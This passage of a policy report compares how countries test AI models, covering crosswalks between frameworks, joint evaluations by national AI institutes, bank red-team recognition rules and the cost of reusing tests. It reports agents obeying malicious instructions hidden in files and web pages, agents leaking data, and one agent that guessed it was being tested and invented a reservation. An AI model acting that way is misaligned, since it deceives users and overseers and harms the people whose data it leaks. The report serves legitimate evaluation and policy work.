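The match is much weaker in the other direction. Regular safety tests do not have to involve an attacker, and NIST also matches Safety 4.1.1 to eight other actions, including the use of benchmarks for bias and hateful content. An insurer that ran only those benchmarks could reasonably tick Safety 4.1.1. The table would then link that tick to an American red-teaming provision that the insurer had done nothing to meet.

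The Chinese test's 1,000 questions, repeated after important updates, are also regular tests for safety and possible harms. The insurer could therefore cite its 94% score under Safety 4.1.1, follow the crosswalk to MS-2.7-007 and appear to have red-teamed a chatbot that nobody had attacked. Each step is plausible but the conclusion is false, so a company should never combine two crosswalks to reach a third framework without reading the provisions themselves.

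The table contains only codes. It does not show how closely two provisions match or in which direction the match holds. None of its rows is blank, so readers cannot tell from it what one framework covers and the other omits. They also cannot use it to judge the quality of a particular test.

### Similar processes and out-of-date maps

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compares whole processes instead of single provisions. It concludes that all the risk-management frameworks it analysed follow a similar, sometimes "functionally equivalent", process, and that interoperability would reduce compliance and enforcement costs.

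The Asian documents fit this pattern fairly well. In Japan and Singapore, companies identify risks, test for them and act on the results. Chinese providers do much the same, but the standards body chooses the risks. The insurer could therefore put one team in charge of testing for all three countries and keep one register of risks. The results would not be interchangeable, however, because the team would produce a score for China and a set of attack records for Japan.

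Companies also need to find out which documents exist. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes new tools intended to bring coherence to this fast-growing field. Searchable databases of laws and policies also help, and two entries on the Asian documents show how useful these databases are and where they can mislead.

Digital Policy Alert's *AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety* correctly identifies who issued Japan's guide and when the country's AI safety institute adopted it, 25 September 2024. But it classifies the voluntary guide as a "testing requirement", and its timeline omits the March 2025 revision. A company that relied on the label might think Japan had made red-teaming compulsory.

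AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers the May 2024 draft of the Chinese standard and describes it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from December 2024. The entry warns that the document may change and refers readers to the official source. The final standard is considerably more detailed than the draft. Such databases are a poor basis for deciding what to test, though they are a good way to find out which documents exist.

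### Whether crosswalks save any testing

A crosswalk can save a company from running a test when the company itself decides how much testing is enough. Japan's and Singapore's guides are voluntary, so the insurer could conclude from the crosswalk's row on red-teaming that its American test was close enough and skip a similar one in Singapore. A business customer might accept the same argument. But if the insurer has misread the match, there may be nobody to point out the mistake.

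Where an authority can reject the evidence, a crosswalk mostly saves paperwork. It helps staff find the right provision, label a report and avoid writing the same description twice, which is useful to a company that deals with a dozen frameworks. But it cannot supply details that the authority needs and the report lacks. For the insurer, a complete log of its test attacks, made with software that testers in both countries already use, would probably prevent more repeat testing than another crosswalk.

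## What happened when national institutes tested the same models together

Crosswalks compare only what documents require. Since 2024, a group of government institutes has made a more direct comparison by running the same tests on the same models in several countries. The scores often differed, and the institutes traced many of the differences to choices that a short report would leave out.

### Who belongs to the network

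The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", a change MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

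| Results published | Who took part | Models | Tests | Who scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | Software |
| From February 2025 | Nine members | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safety prompts in ten languages | People and one AI judge |
| July 2025 | Nine members | Two agents for fraud and leaks, two for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking puzzles | People and two AI judges for fraud and leaks |
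| January 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three agents | 11 everyday tasks, 660 runs | One AI judge, with people checking 10% |
| June 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three agents | 12 everyday tasks, 720 runs | One AI judge, with people checking 10% |

The US is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise. The institutes cared more about methods than about judging particular models. They withheld the names of the models in the last three rows, so an outside authority could not use those scores as evidence about a product.

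### One maths test, three scores

The 2024 pilot is the clearest case of the same model getting different scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama on the same benchmark of school maths problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. They also tested its reading comprehension, with some questions the passage did not answer.

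| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The initial maths results differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, so the institutes exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found two causes, the limit on how much the model could write and the software that picks the final answer out of the text. If the model runs out of space before stating its answer, or the software fails to find it, the model scores zero on that question even if its reasoning was good. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score stayed slightly lower, perhaps because the UK had used different worked examples.

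Differences of this size could determine whether a safety framework requires extra safeguards. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 92%, the American result would have triggered them but Singapore's original result would not.

The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team had told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. Debugging would not close that gap, because the American team was measuring something closer to the model's best performance.

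### Translating the test

The American institute also ran a multilingual benchmark in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers wrote their examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages.

Singapore, Japan and the UK then led a round of testing across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers how well the models' safeguards worked and the quality of their refusals. In the best cases, about 99% of responses passed.

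Agents did much worse than chatbots. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers gave two agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, or the request was easy to handle carelessly. Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B passed 14% to 35%. The chatbot exercise used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

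Agents are also harder to test in translation, because the testers have to translate parts of the tools as well as the tasks. If they change a name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety. In one Hindi task, an agent translated people's names into English and failed because the tool needed an exact match.

Failures to use tools correctly sometimes looked like good behaviour. Model B's pass rate on the leakage tasks was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results concluded that the agents were worse at using their tools in Farsi, so they often could not carry out the malicious instructions. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A regulator in a Farsi-speaking country who saw only the pass rate would conclude that Model B was safer in Farsi.

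### Settings, attempts and tools

In the hacking part of the same exercise, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models, E and F, puzzles in which an agent finds a hidden string by exploiting security flaws. The EU's testers came from the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The testers changed one setting at a time, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a much wider range of actions on the easier puzzles, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's behaviour hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited randomness. (The closing summary by Seah and colleagues swaps the two models, but their analysis points to Model E as the one affected.) In the part on fraud and leaks, the South Korean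 institute found no significant effect of temperature on Model A's safety, so testers cannot assume that a setting will matter equally in every test.

The number of attempts mattered more consistently. Each model tried every puzzle ten times. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model F solved 45 on some tries but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. So for about half of the puzzles, a tester who allowed one attempt could have reached a different result from one who allowed ten. The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

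Doubling the agents' text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, produced almost no extra successes. Both models' gains had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens, though a tester who set a far lower limit would have missed some successes.

The agents also coped fairly well with losing a tool. They normally had one tool for running Python programs and another for running system commands. Without the command tool, they often ran the commands through Python. Success rates fell slightly, and Model E struggled more than Model F. The restriction was mild, however, because the agents still had Python and the command system on their computers.

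Faults in the test environment may have had a larger effect. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's on the easier puzzles. The instructions for one puzzle were to open a file called encrypt.txt, but its name was actually encrypt.py, and four out of ten attempts failed because of this error.

The choice of puzzles affected the score more than any of this. With one standard set-up, Model E solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one. Two frameworks that require a test of hacking ability without specifying the puzzles could therefore lead to either figure for the same model.

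### South Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

In 2026, the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. They agreed on a set of tasks and scoring criteria, and then each built its own version of the test.

In the first results reported in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the best model completed 39.4% of its runs without failing any criterion in Singapore, but only 8.2% in South Korea. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and in the software that connected the model to its tools.

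The institutes refined the design and repeated the test with a new set of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, each of which was run ten times per model in each country. In one task, an assistant schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include an internal reminder to consider suing that company, and the assistant must send this reminder only to colleagues.

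In another task, a customer whose laptop is delayed demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but none of their runs was fully safe.

The two institutes' figures still differed for the same models and tasks.

| Measure | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, correctness criteria met on South Korean tasks | 86.4% | 90.2% |
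| Model B, correctness criteria met on South Korean tasks | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Model B, runs fully correct and safe on Singaporean tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C, runs fully correct on South Korean tasks | 65.4% | 50.0% |

Singapore's team used its own software and simulated or local tools. South Korea's team used Inspect, the British testing software, and connected some agents to live services. Singapore's agents talked to the user directly, while South Korea's had to call a tool to ask a question. In both countries, another AI model played the user and sometimes made things up. In one run, it confirmed a flight reservation that the agent could not verify.

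Part of the gap for Model C comes from how Singapore counted its runs. Eight of the model's 60 runs in Singapore hit the step limit, and the institute excluded them, which gave a success rate of 65.4% (34 of 52). None of the model's South Korean runs hit the limit. If Singapore had counted the eight as failures, its rate would have been 56.7% (34 of 60), and the gap would have been 6.7 points instead of 15.4.

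The disagreement also changed which model looked better. On the South Korean tasks, Model B was more accurate than Model A in Singapore's results but less accurate in South Korea's. Both institutes found Model B the safest of the three overall, so a company that wanted the safest model could have relied on either report. However, three models are too few to show that safety rankings are generally more consistent between institutes than scores are.

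### People and AI models as judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads a log and decides whether the tested model behaved acceptably. It saves people a lot of reading, but in the 2025 tests on fraud and leaks, one of the two judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The other, whose developer claimed support only for English, disagreed on 23% to 41%.

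The judges were usually more lenient than the people. One judge treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked the attempt as a failure, but some judges marked it as a pass. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the people.

In the data-leakage study, the institutes replaced broad questions, such as whether an email contained sensitive information, with narrow factual ones, such as whether it contained an API key (a kind of password for software). In the January round, people and the AI judge still disagreed on safety 18% of the time in both countries, often because the judge treated reading sensitive data as a violation even when the agent had not passed it on.

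By June, disagreement had fallen to 0.7% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 4.4% in South Korea's. The institutes had improved the tasks in the meantime but had also changed the models, so it is hard to say how much the better tasks helped.

Even a very low rate of disagreement between people and the judge can affect the headline result, because a run fails if it breaks a single criterion. In Singapore's sample, people and the judge differed on only three of 408 criteria, but they agreed on every criterion in only 91.7% of the runs.

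Some disagreements came from different readings of the rules. One agent had to summarise a list of software problems and remove any secrets. It read only the titles and never opened the entries that contained the secrets. The AI judge considered this safe, while the human reviewer said the test had not been carried out. The reviewer's answer is more useful to a regulator, who would want to know what the agent does once it has seen a secret.

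### What the network agreed in 2026

In February 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of points they agreed on, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They want testers to state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. In July, the network published *Best Practice* (2026), detailed guidance for third-party evaluators. It builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model scores the answers.

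The most important advice on comparability is to always score models with the same criteria and graders, but to allow different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Under this rule, the three reading scores from 2024 could all be valid measurements of slightly different things, but the faulty extraction of maths answers would still be an error.

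The network also advises testers to:

- keep a few questions for exploring, typically 70–80% for improving prompts and 20–30% for the final score only
- run each question several times and report the uncertainty
- check an AI judge against people on a representative sample
- record the exact model version, the company hosting it, all settings and whether safeguards were on
- keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge

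With these records, the institutes would have found the causes of most of the differences described above sooner. But the network left the interpretation of results out of the guidance, so two institutes could follow every step and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

Members also do not yet know which steps a tester with little money should prioritise, or whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. They cannot measure how often a model recognises a test without saying so. In the June study, one agent did say so when a booking website failed to open. It decided that it was in a demonstration and invented a reservation.

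In February, members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole systems, or what testers should share. Individual institutes have since proposed answers to some of these questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

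### How much applies to red-teaming

The network's guidance explicitly excludes red-teaming. Much of its advice on record-keeping would still help red teams, because their results also depend on the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the judge. If these can change a score when everyone uses the same questions, they can also change it when each team invents its own attacks.

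A human attacker adds another source of variation. In the 2025 agent tests, the testers wrote the attacks in advance and hid them as instructions in files and web pages. Some agents passed because they copied the hidden instruction as ordinary text instead of following it. A red team would have reworded the instruction and tried again, so passing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model would withstand people who adapt.

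A test that relies on a crowd of people is also much harder to repeat than a benchmark, which anyone with the questions and settings can rerun. In Singapore's 2024 challenge on stereotypes, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries drew out over 1,000 biased responses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Another 350 people would probably have drawn out different responses, though a second institute can replay the successful prompts on the same model.

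Scoring would also be less reliable. Narrow factual criteria work when testers know in advance what a leak looks like, but an open-ended red team is supposed to find problems nobody has listed. For those problems, the disagreement between people and AI judges would probably be closer to the 2025 figures than to the June 2026 ones, so people would have to read more of the logs.

Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. The institutes explained the different maths scores by exchanging code and logs, which is safe when the logs contain school arithmetic, but the log of a successful red-team test contains working attacks. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details of jailbreaks and of tests on weapons and hacking. A second tester would need those details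 to explain a different result.

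## How financial regulators came to accept one another's red-team tests

Bank supervisors have long faced the same secrecy problem as the AI institutes. In the EU, one country's authority now follows the test and signs a short attestation without attack details, and authorities in other member states can recognise the test on that basis. This arrangement took eleven years to develop, from the first scheme in 2014 to the technical standards of 2025.

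### Hiring people to attack a bank

Despite its name, threat-led penetration testing is a form of red-teaming. A bank hires attackers to imitate real criminals against the live systems that serve its customers. The G7's *Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2018) calls this "a controlled attempt to compromise the cyber resilience of an entity". The test is "threat-led" because specialists first work out who would plausibly attack this particular bank, and the testers then copy those attackers' methods.

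Almost nobody at the bank knows about the test. The testers might send a fake email to steal a password from someone in the loans department, use the password to enter the internal network, and work their way towards the system that releases payments.

The Bank of England started the first scheme, CBEST. *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, an article in *Vigilance Security Magazine*, described it as the first initiative of its type led by a central bank. British regulators have used it since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Firms that carry out the tests need accreditation from CREST, an industry body.

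Hong Kong's scheme, iCAST, dates from 2016 and is part of a wider cyber assessment by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, considers that the Hong Kong authority directs each exercise less closely than its British and European counterparts do (*Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, 2026).

Voluntary tests under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework, began in May 2018. Each country could adapt the framework, but one of its aims from the start was to let authorities reuse one another's tests. TIBER-EU's *Executive summary* mentions authorities that "seek to rely on each other's assessments" and says this would lighten the burden on firms. For a bank active in several countries, one authority would lead the test and conduct it jointly with the others.

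### What the banks complained about

A bank that worked in several countries could be subject to several of these schemes. In *A Framework for Threat-Led Penetration Testing in the Financial Services Industry* (2020), GFMA, a global alliance of financial trade associations, complained about the "proliferation" of compulsory testing regimes. Its main concern was that a test can crash live systems and that the results, "even if anonymized, can provide a clear roadmap to attack a firm". GFMA wanted regulators to accept a single test of any process that a bank uses in several places.

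Its European member, AFME, was more specific in *DORA* (2024), a response to draft EU rules. Large banks often run their branches and subsidiaries on the same computers, with one security team defending all of them. A second authority could therefore order another test of "the exact same ICT infrastructure" and learn little from it. Tests for different countries could also overlap and interfere with each other. AFME expected a shortage of qualified testers to push up their prices.

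AFME's members had an interest in fewer tests, and AFME gave no figure for the cost of the duplicate ones. It also wanted to let the largest banks use their own staff as testers and to allow attacks shorter than the proposed 12 weeks, which could have weakened the tests. But EU lawmakers had already reached much the same conclusion about duplication. A recital to their Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 (DORA), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*, states that without EU action, testing would stay inconsistent and lack a system of mutual recognition.

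### Common elements, then binding rules

The G7's paper of October 2018 has six elements: scoping and risk management, resourcing, threat intelligence, the attack, closure and remediation, and sharing anonymous lessons across the sector. It is not binding and leaves room for local differences, but it lists "mutual acceptance of test results" among its objectives. It advises a bank that wants several authorities to accept one test to involve all of them while setting the scope, and to find out early whether any of them insists on outside testers.

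The G7's Hiroshima code for AI, published five years later, has no such objective. The financial paper also had more practical experience behind it, since the Bank of England had been running tests for four years when the paper was published.

DORA turned the common approach into law. Financial firms that the authorities select must carry out a test at least every three years, though an authority can ask for more or less frequent tests (Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces the article). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the details and closely follows TIBER-EU. By default it covers systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, and some stock exchanges. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test.

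| Role | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few of the bank's own staff | Manage the test in secret, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous |
| Blue team | The bank's defenders | Respond as they would to a real attack, because they do not know about the test |
| Threat intelligence provider | Outside specialists | Work out who might attack the bank, and how |
| Testers, or red team | Outside specialists or, for some firms, their own staff | Carry out the attack |
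| Test managers | The authority's staff | Approve the main documents and follow every phase |

The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep a bank's test managers out of its ordinary supervision during the test. This should make the bank's staff more candid.

A test goes through four phases:

1. Once the authority has notified the bank, the bank has three months to send a plan and six to send a scope document. It lists all its critical functions and explains why it has left any of them out.
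2. The threat intelligence provider looks for leaked passwords, lookalike web addresses and other openings, typically for about four weeks. The bank then chooses at least three attack scenarios. Between them they must cover loss of service, corruption of data and leaks.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the later stages of the attack too.
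4. The testers report within four weeks and the defenders within ten. The two sides replay the attack together. Once the authority has checked their reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing each weakness.

A bank that uses all the time it has will need about 60 weeks, not counting the wait for approvals.

The red team must also have a manager with at least five years' experience and two or more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Their firm must supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire less qualified people if it takes measures against the extra risk and records those measures. AFME called the five-year minimum "overly arbitrary" and preferred accreditation, as in Britain. An authority in another country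 can check years of experience without knowing the testers, although experience is a crude measure of skill.

### What the attestation contains

After the test, the authority gives the bank an attestation confirming that it followed the rules. The purpose, in the wording that Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces, is "to allow for mutual recognition" between authorities. The attestation must include:

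- the start and end dates, and how many days the attack lasted
- the critical functions in scope, and any that the testers did not get to
- whether the bank used its own staff as testers
- other financial firms, technology suppliers and authorities that took part
- the documents that the authority examined

The attestation does not have to mention any weakness or method of attack, and it has no grade. A bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one that kept them out. This is sensible, since a bank that needed a good result would have a reason to hire weak testers. The second authority can also rely on the first having seen the details, so fewer copies of them have to be shared.

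The attestation gives slightly too little detail about what the test covered. AFME had asked for it to list the shared computer systems and defensive teams covered, which would show another authority whether its own test would be redundant. The Commission's final list includes only the functions, so an authority that wants to know about the systems has to read the separate test summary.

### One bank, three branches

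Take a hypothetical Danish bank with branches in Sweden, Finland and Hong Kong, all of which send payments through one system in Copenhagen.

The Danish authority tells the bank to arrange a test. The bank's plan lists the critical functions it operates in other EU countries, so the authority can see that the Swedish and Finnish branches depend on the payment system. It informs the Swedish and Finnish authorities, which have 20 working days to respond. If the Swedish authority assigns its own test manager and the Finnish one asks to observe, the Danish authority still leads the test and makes the decisions.

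The testers trick an employee in Stockholm into giving up a password, and nine weeks later they reach the payment system. After the replay, and once the bank has planned its repairs, the Danish authority signs a single attestation. The Finnish authority receives it with the scope document, the summary and the repair plan, and can treat the payment system as tested. Under three unconnected national schemes, the bank might have needed three teams to attack the same computers.

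If the Finnish branch runs its own mortgage system that the test left out, the attestation provides no evidence about that system. If the Finnish business were a subsidiary, which is a separate company, it could have its own duty to test. The authorities would then assess whether one joint test could cover both companies. The Commission prefers a joint test where it would save money without making the testing worse.

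The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) is not part of these arrangements. The bank could invite the HKMA to help set the scope of the test, as the G7 advised, and the HKMA might accept the result. But the HKMA could also insist on an iCAST exercise against the same system in Copenhagen.

### What authorities can still refuse

Even inside the EU, recognition is not fully automatic. The attestation is meant to "allow" recognition, and the Commission's standards on cooperation contain no rule requiring one authority to accept another's attestation. The lead authority can reject the proposed testers, the scope or the attack plan. A bank that breaks confidentiality risks getting no attestation. The standards are so new, and a test takes so long, that few banks can have completed one under them by the end of 2026. It is not yet known how often authorities will turn down an attestation.

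Recognition outside the EU has hardly begun. In 2024, AFME asked for a reference to non-EU countries, but the final article on mutual recognition covers only member states. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes CBEST as a tool that can work alongside other countries' regulators and frameworks. This allows a joint test if everyone agrees to it beforehand, but does not oblige anyone to accept a test that is already finished.

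In June 2026, the MFSA compared TIBER-EU step by step with four non-EU schemes. It found the British and Canadian schemes most similar, largely because the regulator oversees each test. The Hong Kong scheme and one from Singapore's banking association matched less well, although they also use threat intelligence and simulated attacks. Oversight by a public authority seems to have mattered more than the testers' methods.

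The MFSA's comparison is meant to help banks and authorities judge whether a tester's experience in London or Hong Kong should count towards the EU's requirements. This is useful when testers are scarce, as the Bank of Italy found in its own market. The MFSA stated that the comparison does not establish equivalence, and a bank will find it harder to have a completed foreign test recognised in the EU than a tester will to have foreign experience recognised.

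### How much of this would work for AI

Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cyber red-teaming, which would bring much of this practice to AI. Some of it already applies. The EU's rules cover the systems that support critical functions, and if a bank gave an email assistant access to its payment system, testers imitating criminals would have good reason to attack the assistant.

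A bank's scope document and attack plan do most of what Sinha and colleagues want written rules of engagement to do. Sinha and colleagues also give an example of why companies should share information about flaws. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same flaw. The anonymous sector-wide lessons in the G7's sixth element are meant to help with this kind of failure.

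Two teams of human attackers would not take the same route through a bank, but authorities can still recognise the test because the attestation certifies how the test was done rather than its findings. This weakens the objection that the analogy fails because a language model may respond differently each time to the same attack. Variable outputs become a serious problem when an authority needs a number, such as the share of attacks that a model resists. Sinha and colleagues suggest randomised testing for this, which takes many more attempts.

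Frequent model updates weaken the analogy more. Banks also change their software all the time, but testing them every three years still makes sense because much of the test examines how well people notice and handle an attack. A test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon examines that model, and the result may be a poor guide to its successor. An authority could instead attest to the developer's testing procedures, which change more slowly, but it would still not know what the new model can do.

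Repairs are a related difficulty. For every weakness, a bank has to identify the root cause, propose a remedy and say when it expects to finish. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. They recommend layers of defence around the model to make attacks harder, and point out that security engineers have lived with some unfixable flaws for years. This advice is reasonable, but a developer who followed it could rarely promise to fix a weakness by a given date.

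There is also no agreed list of harms for AI. Financial supervisors all agree that criminals should not be able to release a bank's payments, so the parties to a test can settle on flags fairly easily. China's standard for chatbots, by contrast, covers political content that California's law on frontier models leaves out. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting psychologists about harm to users and virologists about weapons. These experts can improve a test, but they cannot decide for two governments which harms should count. Recognition would have to start with biological weapons and hacking, where the lists already overlap.

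The set of supervisors is the hardest part to copy. Each authority in the Danish example has a legal role in the test and staff to follow it. In AI, the EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act's testing duty, but the UK's institute tests models only by agreement, and California's emergency office mostly receives reports. There are few pairs of authorities where one could sign an attestation and the other could accept it instead of running its own test.

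The AI Office also supervises frontier models for the whole EU, so developers need regulators in the EU, Britain, the United States and Asia to accept one another's tests, rather than regulators in Denmark and Finland. Financial regulators have not yet managed that for banks across those regions.

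## One model release under several frameworks: what must be repeated and what it costs

A hypothetical Californian developer has trained a new frontier model and built a chat assistant on it. It wants to release both on the same day in the UK, the EU, California, Japan and Singapore. Its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it has signed the EU's code of practice. Only the EU and California could fine it, but its customers elsewhere expect it to follow local guidance.

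| Question | UK | EU | California | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as red-teaming? | Testing from an adversary's perspective | "Adversarial testing", which the Act does not define | The law does not mention it | A 15-step attack on the whole system | Probing for blind spots that benchmarks miss |
| Which organisations and models does it cover? | Developers of the most capable models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large ones | Companies that build or provide systems based on language models | Companies with applications based on language models |
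| Which risks must the test address? | Dangerous capabilities, lack of control, societal harms, system security | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and others the provider finds | Catastrophic risks only | Seven subjects, including toxic output, fairness, privacy and security | Inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leaks, adversarial prompts |
| Who tests, and with what access? | Staff and outsiders, who can retrain the model and remove its safeguards | Staff and usually outsiders, with 20 business days as a suggested minimum | The developer decides | People independent of the system's manager | The company, which tests outputs and components |
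| What must they report, and to whom? | Full details to government, a general version to the public | A detailed report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | A public summary | A closely guarded internal report | Nothing, because the guide is voluntary |
| Does anyone else accept the result? | No provision | The AI Office may accept a foreign test as evidence | Only federal incident reporting can count | Other organisations' results can help to plan attacks | The company judges its own tests |

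### Four kinds of difference

The table shows four kinds of difference: the same demand in other words, a stricter version of a shared demand, an additional demand, and a real conflict.

Frameworks make the same demand about biological weapons in different words. The UK government treats help with them as a dangerous capability, the EU code puts them on its fixed list, and California counts expert-level help with them as a catastrophic risk. The developer can run one test for all three. It can also save some writing, because California lets developers publish the transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the system card that often accompanies a new model. But someone still has to match the terms, and *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that standards bodies' vocabularies for risk and evidence only partly overlap and that translating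 between them is "slow and error-prone".

A developer can sometimes satisfy two frameworks by meeting the stricter one. The UK government wants outside evaluators to have "sufficient time", while the EU code suggests at least 20 business days, so a developer that allows 20 business days or more can probably satisfy both. Bhagwat Swaroop, who runs the software company Sonatype, expects companies to handle many AI rules this way. In TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026), he recalls that when each American state passed its own data breach law, companies followed the strictest one everywhere instead of building 50 compliance programmes. This works when demands differ only in degree. Testing a model with its safeguards and testing it without them are different kinds of test, so the developer needs to do both.

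The additional demands vary more. Those from Japan and Singapore mean more testing, while those from the UK and California mostly mean more paperwork. For Japan, the developer has to attack the assistant's database and filters as well as the model. For Singapore, it should test for content that is offensive or illegal locally. The UK government wants to be told when a model crosses a risk threshold, and again before release once the developer has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. California requires a summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months.

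A developer can follow California's disclosure rules without breaking the EU's. California requires a public summary of the developer's risk assessments, while the EU's AI Office receives its evidence in confidence. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, as long as the developer keeps the full version for five years, so the developer can publish a summary and send the details to the AI Office. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under California's rules, so tests for the EU before release do not trigger the publication duty early. The other three frameworks are voluntary, so the developer can always drop a provision that conflicts with the law.

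Conflicts are more likely to come from secrecy around a particular test. The UK government suggests that tests that involve national security may need a secure environment and officials with security clearance. If the developer could not pass on the logs of such a test, it would have to repeat the work for the AI Office. UK AISI, a testing institute, cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It also says its tests are not "government safety certificates".

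Swaroop thinks a patchwork of state laws becomes costly when states require conflicting technical measures. The five frameworks contain few such conflicts. More could arise if California, Oregon and Illinois, which are all exploring laws on emergency shutdown, each specified a different mechanism.

### What reuse would save

Suppose a developer faces n frameworks, and testing for each takes T tester-days (a tester-day is one person testing for one day). Of those T days, s go on work that all the frameworks share. Adapting the shared evidence to each framework takes d days.

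Without reuse, the developer spends nT days. With reuse, it does the common work once, does the remaining T − s days separately for each framework, and adapts the shared evidence n times. The saving is:

nT − [s + n(T − s) + nd] = (n − 1)s − nd

The illustrative figures below are based on five frameworks, with 100 tester-days for each and 10 days to adapt the evidence to each. Five separate tests would therefore take 500 tester-days.

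| Days of testing common to all (s) | Total with reuse | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | −50 |
| 12.5 | 500 | 0 |
| 20 | 470 | 30 |
| 60 | 310 | 190 |

At an assumed $2,000 per tester-day, the developer would save $380,000 with 60 common days but only $60,000 with 20.

The number of days saved depends mainly on how much testing the frameworks have in common. Each extra day of common testing saves the developer four days of repeat testing, while adapting the evidence takes 50 days regardless of the amount. With 20 days of common testing, halving the adaptation time would save another 25 days, while raising the overlap to 60 days would save another 160. The length of each test doesn't affect the number of days saved, only their share of the total.

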